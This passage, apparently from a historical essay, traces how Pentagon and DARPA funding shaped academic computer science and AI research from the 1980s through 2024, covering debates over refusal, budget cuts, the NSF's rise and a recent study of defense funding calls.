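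Dependence seems to have made criticism riskier, especially for people without tenure, but didn't stop it. Communications of the ACM, the main magazine of the field's professional society, published the CPSR assessment in 1985 and later Thompson's article. CPSR grew to 3,100 dues-paying members in 21 chapters by 1988–89, under Winograd's presidency.

Pre-publication review, which Thompson believed DARPA first enforced under Strategic Computing, was a more direct threat. In 1984 Harvard joined Stanford, Caltech and MIT in telling the Defense Department that they would stop taking its research money if it insisted on reviewing their reports. Thompson's account, two years later, suggests that review clauses ended up in contracts anyway.

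The Pentagon and the National Security Agency also claimed the right to withdraw papers from conferences, make attendees sign secrecy agreements and, on rare occasions, cancel entire meetings. The presidents of 12 technical societies protested in a letter to the defense secretary, Caspar Weinberger, and got some reassurances. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the computer scientists' own society, did not sign the letter, which Thompson found humiliating.

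Thompson did not name any paper that a sponsor had blocked. He thought scientists were so far "holding the DoD at bay", but he worried about how long they could keep it up. The review clauses are good evidence that the Pentagon had acquired a means of control, but much weaker evidence that it had used those clauses to suppress university research.

### Whether civilian money could have replaced it

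Thompson wanted computer scientists to press the National Science Board, which oversees the NSF, to lobby Congress for civilian projects worth billions of dollars. He also wanted the Commerce Department to spend billions on common standards for networks, operating systems and typesetting languages. He preferred the NSF as a sponsor because its peer review provided steadier support than the Pentagon's "boom-or-bust" cycles.

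The amount of money going to universities was not the obstacle. They received about $21 million from Strategic Computing in its first year, equal to 1.5 percent of the NSF's $1.4 billion budget. Military research and development spending was due to rise by $8 billion in 1986 alone, more than five times the NSF's entire budget.

McCarthy explained in his essay why the politics were harder. He wrote that Congress had never been very enthusiastic about pure research, and he doubted that it would pay for much more. He was also defending what he called basic technological research, which aims to create a new technical capability without serving a particular mission. He thought this work had no reliable civilian sponsor. He put integrated circuits in this category, along with most of his own laboratory's work. The NSF supported science, NASA had dropped projects that did not serve its approved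 missions, and engineering schools had drifted toward theory. A computer scientist who gave up defense money for this kind of work might find nobody else willing to pay for it.

That argument is a strong reply to anyone who thought researchers could easily switch sponsors, but a weaker defense of the Pentagon. If military support rested partly on a swindle, it could end whenever Congress looked closely, as it had with the Mansfield Amendment. Thompson cited the same amendment as a reason not to rely on the Defense Department for basic science.

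The NSF also had some ties to the military. Science for the People reported that the NSF was funding advanced computer design at Princeton jointly with DARPA and the Navy, and that the NSF's director wanted more such partnerships. Giving the NSF more money would therefore not automatically have made research more independent of the military.

Defenders of military funding could also point to its civilian results. By April 1987, according to Corcoran (1987) in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, Strategic Computing emphasized technology that would give American industry an edge. Critics could cite a 1977 study by the National Academy of Engineering, which found that, with few exceptions, technology from federal programs since the Second World War had not led to widespread commercial spin-offs. Computing looks like one of the exceptions, since DARPA's chip-making service had already helped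 to produce Silicon Graphics.

Computer networks are the best test, because Thompson made a prediction about them. DARPA had built the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, and he complained that most federal money for networking was now going into turning its ideas into a military network called MILNET. He expected civilians to end up with a "tower of Babel" of machines that could not communicate with each other. He was wrong. By the end of the decade, as Finn and DuPont note, the ARPANET was giving way to the NSF's own network, NSFNET, and soon afterwards to the commercial internet. Military research had been far more useful to civilians than he expected, but a civilian agency had taken over the next stage, roughly as he had asked.

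### Debate instead of refusal

In a note of December 1984, McCarthy proposed an organization of computer professionals that would look for useful civilian applications, such as databases to expose people with bogus medical degrees. He suggested calling it Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, a name CPSR had already been using for two years.

Beusmans and Wieckert (1989), in *Computing, research, and war*, took a position between McCarthy's and that of the researchers who refused all military money. They wrote that responsible computer scientists did not have to turn down military support or jobs, though some were justified in doing so. They called for open debate about the field's connection to the military, not a complete separation, and thought students hardly ever heard such debate. One of their students, a computer science major, reported not having realized how much the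 field's advances mattered to the military.

This requires much less of people than refusal does, and it doesn't reduce anyone's dependence on the Pentagon. It responds to Thompson's worry about silence, but it runs into the same problem. Beusmans and Wieckert worked at the University of California, Irvine, which they said had the only computer science department in the country with an active research program on computing's social effects. Even there, they found it hard to get support for work on the military's role. People who chose such topics had trouble getting jobs or promotions because the field did not consider the work mainstream research. The two taught an undergraduate course on military computing in 1987 with campus teaching funds and a grant from the Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation, and said they could not have done it without that money.

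## How the sources of AI research money changed after 1987

Jack Schwartz, a mathematician from New York University, took over DARPA's computing office in November 1987. He thought artificial intelligence was possible in principle but nowhere near ready, and he moved money out of it. The office's combined budget for AI and robotics, including the relevant parts of Strategic Computing, fell from $47 million in 1987 to less than $31 million in 1989. Strategic Computing as a whole received $132 million in 1988, its highest yearly figure, so a general shortage of money doesn't fully explain the cuts. They came mostly from Schwartz's own judgment, which his superiors supported.

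The laboratories had already been through one round of cuts. Roland and Shiman write that in 1985 James Tegnalia, DARPA's acting director, who cared more about weapons than computers, broke a promise to restore money for an MIT contract. The automatic budget cuts of 1986 then helped reduce the computing budget from $244.5 million in January to $169.4 million by July. Carnegie Mellon got one self-driving vehicle instead of five, and Columbia University lost DARPA's support for two parallel computers.

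Stephen Squires, who managed the parallel computing projects, made up part of the loss with money from SDI. The missile-defense office contributed $15.2 million in fiscal 1987 and a total of $209.2 million by fiscal 1992, some of it for work at Carnegie Mellon. This made it harder for researchers to separate the two programs. Someone who had signed the pledge to refuse SDI money might now be working on a DARPA project that SDI partly paid for.

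### What Schwartz cut and what he kept

Schwartz compared DARPA's managers to swimmers, who choose a destination and struggle toward it regardless of the current. He preferred to be a surfer, waiting for a technology that was already advancing and spending money where a little would have a large effect. An IBM official had told him that the company spent a billion dollars a year just to keep up with Japanese mainframes, and he considered government programs "a drop in the bucket" by comparison.

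He objected to AI for practical reasons. Computers were still too slow, and methods that worked on small problems failed on large ones. He thought more money would not produce the missing ideas.

Schwartz went around the country asking AI researchers to justify their funding. At Carnegie Mellon, Allen Newell and Raj Reddy led a half-hour briefing with measurements of three years of progress in speech recognition, autonomous navigation and language processing. Schwartz told them he saw no improvement. When they asked what he meant, he said he "didn't see any new ideas", and later wrote an unfavorable evaluation. One researcher concluded that they would have failed whatever they did. But Edward Feigenbaum, the leading advocate of expert systems at Stanford, thought Schwartz had treated him fairly.

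Roland and Shiman liken Schwartz to George Heilmeier, who had demanded results from the same laboratories in the 1970s. But the Carnegie Mellon group had produced results, by the measures DARPA had taught its contractors to use. Schwartz wanted new ideas, which is closer to what a reviewer at a science agency would ask for. A laboratory that had spent years adapting to one standard could lose money when the standard changed.

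The budget for expert systems had risen to $5.2 million in 1988, but Schwartz cut it to $3 million by 1990. He also ended the autonomous land vehicle project and gave the basic AI program $21.8 million instead of the planned $30.6 million.

He spared other work. Although he had just marked down Carnegie Mellon, he gave its NavLab more money, partly because of the prestige of Takeo Kanade, the professor behind it. He also increased funding for speech recognition, where researchers were developing standard tests to compare systems. And he started new programs in machine learning and in neural networks, which are loosely modeled on the brain and led to today's AI systems.

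He favored parallel computing. He had helped design a parallel machine at New York University and had first dealt with DARPA when he applied for Strategic Computing money to develop it. A researcher's prospects could thus depend heavily on the background of one person in Washington, although his background doesn't show that he was wrong about which field was advancing faster.

DARPA's AI program managers fought the cuts. In November 1987 two of them, Robert Simpson and Allen Sears, called Reddy, who was also president of the field's professional society, and urgently asked him for a list of major accomplishments. Simpson compiled his own list of more than 80 working or prototype systems. He said he could fund AI research for a decade for the price of one bomber. Schwartz was unmoved, but Craig Fields, who became DARPA's director in 1989, restored much of the basic AI money for 1991.

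### Whether civilian agencies filled the gap

By 1988, civilian agencies had increased their spending on AI. The National Research Council's federal figures for 1984 to 1988 show that DARPA's spending on basic AI research fell by $8 million in 1988, while spending by civilian agencies rose by $8.5 million, so the total hardly changed.

| Federal AI research | 1984 | 1988 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic research, all agencies | $44.1 million | $86 million |
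| Pentagon's share of basic | 73% | 59% |
| Applied research, all agencies | $61.5 million | $188 million |
| Pentagon's share of applied | 92% | 95% |
| Pentagon's share of both together | 84% | 84% |

The last row comes from adding the other figures. The Pentagon's share of basic research funding fell, but applied research, which it funded almost entirely, grew faster, so its share of all federal AI money stayed the same.

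The applied figures are too high, however, because they include all $49 million that Strategic Computing spent in 1984, although AI accounted for only 13 percent of it. Leaving the program out altogether makes little difference to the trend. The Pentagon's share then goes from 70 percent to 72 percent.

The new civilian money did not necessarily reach the laboratories that DARPA had cut. MIT's AI laboratory became more dependent on the Pentagon between 1984 and 1991. The growth of civilian funding probably did more for researchers outside the old centers of excellence, though the federal totals don't show who received it.

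### Supercomputers and the 1994 vote

In late 1987 William Graham, President Reagan's science adviser, sent Congress a plan for high-performance computing. It proposed $1.74 billion over five years, in addition to the roughly $500 million a year that federal agencies were already spending. The money would go to parallel computers, software, networks and basic research. Squires helped write the plan, which resembled Strategic Computing in many ways but left out AI.

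The new high-performance computing program gradually absorbed Strategic Computing. DARPA stopped publishing annual reports on the older program after 1988, and its budget line disappeared in 1993. Computer science as a whole gained from the change, since several agencies now paid for the work and the sums were larger. AI groups benefited less because the new program's showpieces were "grand challenges" such as weather prediction, which needed fast arithmetic more than reasoning.

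DARPA continued to fund AI, but increasingly as part of other programs. In 1995, its applied program in intelligent systems and software received about $60 million. The budget that included some of its basic AI research fell from $35 million in 1991 to $22 million in 1996.

The next threat came from Congress and affected every field. In 1994 the House of Representatives voted to cut the Defense Department's university research funding by $900 million, or 60 percent. In a briefing paper reprinted in MIT News' *Cuts in DOD research threaten US preparedness* (1994), MIT's government affairs office estimated that MIT would lose $34 million to $40 million and asked friends of the university to lobby the Senate.

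The Pentagon paid for 18 percent of MIT's research in fiscal 1993, so a 60 percent cut spread evenly would have taken about 11 percent of the university's research money. At 1990 funding levels, the same cut would have taken a much larger share from MIT's two computing laboratories, about $10 million of the $23.2 million they spent on research, or 43 percent.

These are estimates of what MIT would lose under a bill that the Senate had not yet considered and that MIT was trying to stop. Two years earlier, a faculty committee had warned that some of the university's laboratories relied too much on defense money. The lobbying paper did not repeat that warning. It argued that the research had helped win the Gulf War and created whole industries, and it called for all the money to be restored.

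### DARPA under Tether

Anthony Tether, an engineer who had worked for both the Pentagon and military contractors, became DARPA's director in 2001. University computer scientists soon complained that he was abandoning long-term research, but they had only anecdotes as evidence until the Senate Armed Services Committee asked DARPA for figures in 2005. *The Future of Computer Science Research in the U.S.* (2005), the record of a House Committee on Science hearing held that May, includes DARPA's figures. The agency's spending on computer science rose from $546 million in fiscal 2001 to $583 million in fiscal 2004, but the part that went to universities fell from $214 million to $123 million, or from 39 percent of the total to 21 percent.

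DARPA gave several reasons for the drop in its university funding, according to *Computing Research Gains Congressional Focus* (Harsha, 2005), a newsletter article from the Computing Research Association, the field's lobby in Washington. The agency said that its supercomputer program had moved from research to construction, that more of its work was now classified, and that Congress had ended a controversial surveillance program in which universities took part. It also said that research on "intelligent software" had matured. University money for that work fell from about $28 million to $8 million.

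Some of these reasons are stronger than others. The surveillance program had brought universities only $11 million or $12 million a year, about an eighth of the total drop. Intelligent software and unclassified computer security account for another $36 million of it. DARPA judged that a line of AI research had matured, but researchers answered that there were plenty of new areas to study.

The drop also looks smaller on a broader count. DARPA's first figures left out classified work and work that universities did as subcontractors to companies. IEEE Spectrum's *US Defense Dollars for Computer Science Plunge* reported that, with both included, university funding fell from $215 million in 2002 to $161 million in 2004, a drop of 25 percent instead of 41 percent. The added funding was $8 million in 2002 and $38 million in 2004. Part of the apparent withdrawal was therefore probably a shift, with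 universities working more often for defense contractors than directly for DARPA.

In February 2005, the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reported that DARPA had classified work in areas that used to be open, barred universities from leading some projects and shortened contracts to between 18 and 24 months. The report, excerpted in the Computing Research Association's *Defense Science Board on the Impact of Changes to DARPA IT R&D* (2005), also says that most of DARPA's money for university computer science came from its applied research budget, not the basic one. Universities could therefore lose a great deal of DARPA funding even if the agency left its basic research budget alone.

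Some researchers turned down the new terms. John Markoff reported in the New York Times, in an article the House committee reprinted, that Leonard Kleinrock, one of the ARPANET's creators, had refused a DARPA project because he could employ only American graduate students on it. Edward Lee at Berkeley, however, agreed to DARPA's request not to publish a final report, though the data were already widely available. Professors had fought over much the same conditions in the 1980s, but DARPA now seemed less worried about losing them.

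Tether denied that he had turned against universities. He told the committee that DARPA gave them about $450 million a year across all fields, plus $75 million through other contractors in fiscal 2003. He suggested that computer scientists were losing out because research now combined several disciplines. He was also funding what he called cognitive computing, or machines that learn, and said the computer scientists of the 1990s had not followed the field in that direction.

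DARPA found a cheaper way to get universities to work on robot vehicles. It offered $2 million to the first team whose vehicle could cover a set course of about a hundred miles in under ten hours, and 195 teams entered, 35 of them from universities. DARPA had paid contractors to attempt something similar in the 1980s, but this time it would pay only the winner.

The best evidence against Tether comes from his successor as DARPA director, Dugan (2010), who told Congress that the agency's funding for research universities fell by about half in real terms between 2001 and 2008. She also said that yearly decisions on whether to continue a project had made it hard for professors to commit to graduate students. A new director has some reason to exaggerate the problems she inherited, but her figure covers universities in general, whereas Tether had shown the committee a chart of selected ones. The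 Computing Community Consortium, which represents computing researchers, wrote in 2010 that his chart had left out some key institutions and the most recent year.

Robert Kahn, who had started Strategic Computing partly to restore basic research at universities, did not join the protest. "People think it should stay the same, but times have changed," he told Markoff.

### The National Science Foundation takes over

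The NSF had become the main federal sponsor of academic computer science by this time, as Clark Thompson had wanted in 1986. Its funding for the field doubled between 1999 and 2005, to nearly $500 million. According to the House committee, the NSF's share of federal money for university research in mathematics and computer science rose from 55 percent in fiscal 2000 to 65 percent in fiscal 2004.

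Competition for NSF computing grants grew. The agency's computing directorate received about 2,000 proposals in 1999 and 6,500 in 2004, and it was funding only 16 percent of them, the lowest rate of any part of the agency. The head of the directorate partly blamed DARPA. The committee's staff were more cautious, noting that the leading departments had hired nearly 300 more professors in four years and that scientists in other fields were also applying.

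DARPA's program managers chose which projects to fund, while the NSF sent proposals to panels of other researchers, who tended to be more cautious. Most computer scientists wanted both kinds of funding, because a field that relied on the NSF was less exposed to cuts by one official like Schwartz but also less likely to find a sponsor who would put a lot of money into an unpopular idea.

Companies offered little alternative funding in 2005, when Markoff reported that most American firms had largely given up basic research. The Pentagon remained a large sponsor of university research in general. At a U.S. House of Representatives hearing in March 2011, a speaker put the Pentagon's basic research funding for universities at $1.2 billion, in fields from mathematics to environmental science.

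### What the Pentagon asks researchers for

Lucy Suchman, who helped found CPSR in the early 1980s, returned to the subject four decades later with two younger researchers. In *Basic Research, Lethal Effects*, Widder, Gururaja and Suchman (2024) studied the Defense Department's calls for academics to apply for funding. They started with 46,175 documents from the government's grants website, dated 2007 to 2023, and narrowed them to 7,187 from the Defense Department. They built a searchable database, grouped calls reissued from year to year, and used software to sort passages by topic. Then they read a selection closely, including three long-running basic research programs and a set of DARPA calls that mentioned AI.

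Researchers found that funding calls for basic research were often aimed at military uses. One fellowship for "blue sky" work defined basic research as research with no specific application in mind, but required it to relate to long-term national security needs. In 2016 the fellowship's neuroscience section called for devices to help people recover from brain injuries. Later versions called instead for ways to connect soldiers' brains to AI systems.

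Researchers also influenced what the military asked for. New techniques appeared in the Department of Defense's funding calls shortly after they became popular among researchers. In some calls from 2017 and 2018, the department dismissed deep learning, the use of large neural networks, as too fragile for military systems, and in several it told applicants not to use it. By the early 2020s it was asking for AI in fields as distant as materials science. Widder and colleagues call this "mutual enlistment", in which researchers supply promising methods and the military supplies problems and money.

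This account is more convincing than one in which the Pentagon simply gives orders, and it fits the 1980s well, when people from the leading laboratories helped write DARPA's plans. It also suggests that the department now follows researchers more than it used to, at least in these university programs. DARPA built up AI when few others would pay for it, whereas the recent calls tended to take up techniques that researchers had already made popular.

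Widder and colleagues point out some of the limits of this evidence. An announcement describes what an agency hopes to fund, not who applied, which proposals won or what the winners did with the money. A professor may add a sentence about battlefields to a proposal and then do the same research as before. The three researchers chose documents for what they might reveal, so their examples can't show how common a pattern is. They also didn't compare the military calls with civilian ones, which may follow academic fashion just as closely. They openly criticize military research, though one of them, Sireesh Gururaja of Carnegie Mellon, acknowledges that military funding partly supports his own work.

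Widder and colleagues describe the Defense Department as still a major investor in AI "even amidst the ascendance of corporate players". The department asked Congress for $1.8 billion for AI research, development and testing for 2024. This figure doesn't measure university funding, since basic and applied research together made up less than 10 percent of the department's research and development spending in 2022. Widder and colleagues also mention growing concern about "corporate capture" of AI research, but they don't measure how much of the research companies fund or test whether dependence on companies works the same way as dependence on military money.

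The Defense Department still supplied 42 percent of Carnegie Mellon's research funding in 2023, more than twice its share at MIT in the early 1990s. The comparison may be unfair, because MIT's figure leaves out Lincoln Laboratory, and Carnegie Mellon's may include the Software Engineering Institute.

The university's rules allow restricted research in semi-independent units and, by exception, in ordinary departments. Its computer scientists have debated the difference between weapons and other military work. They counted a large autonomous vehicle called Crusher as non-weapons research because the university had not mounted weapons on it. By 2024 students were resisting the university's defense work, according to a local news report that Widder and colleagues cite.
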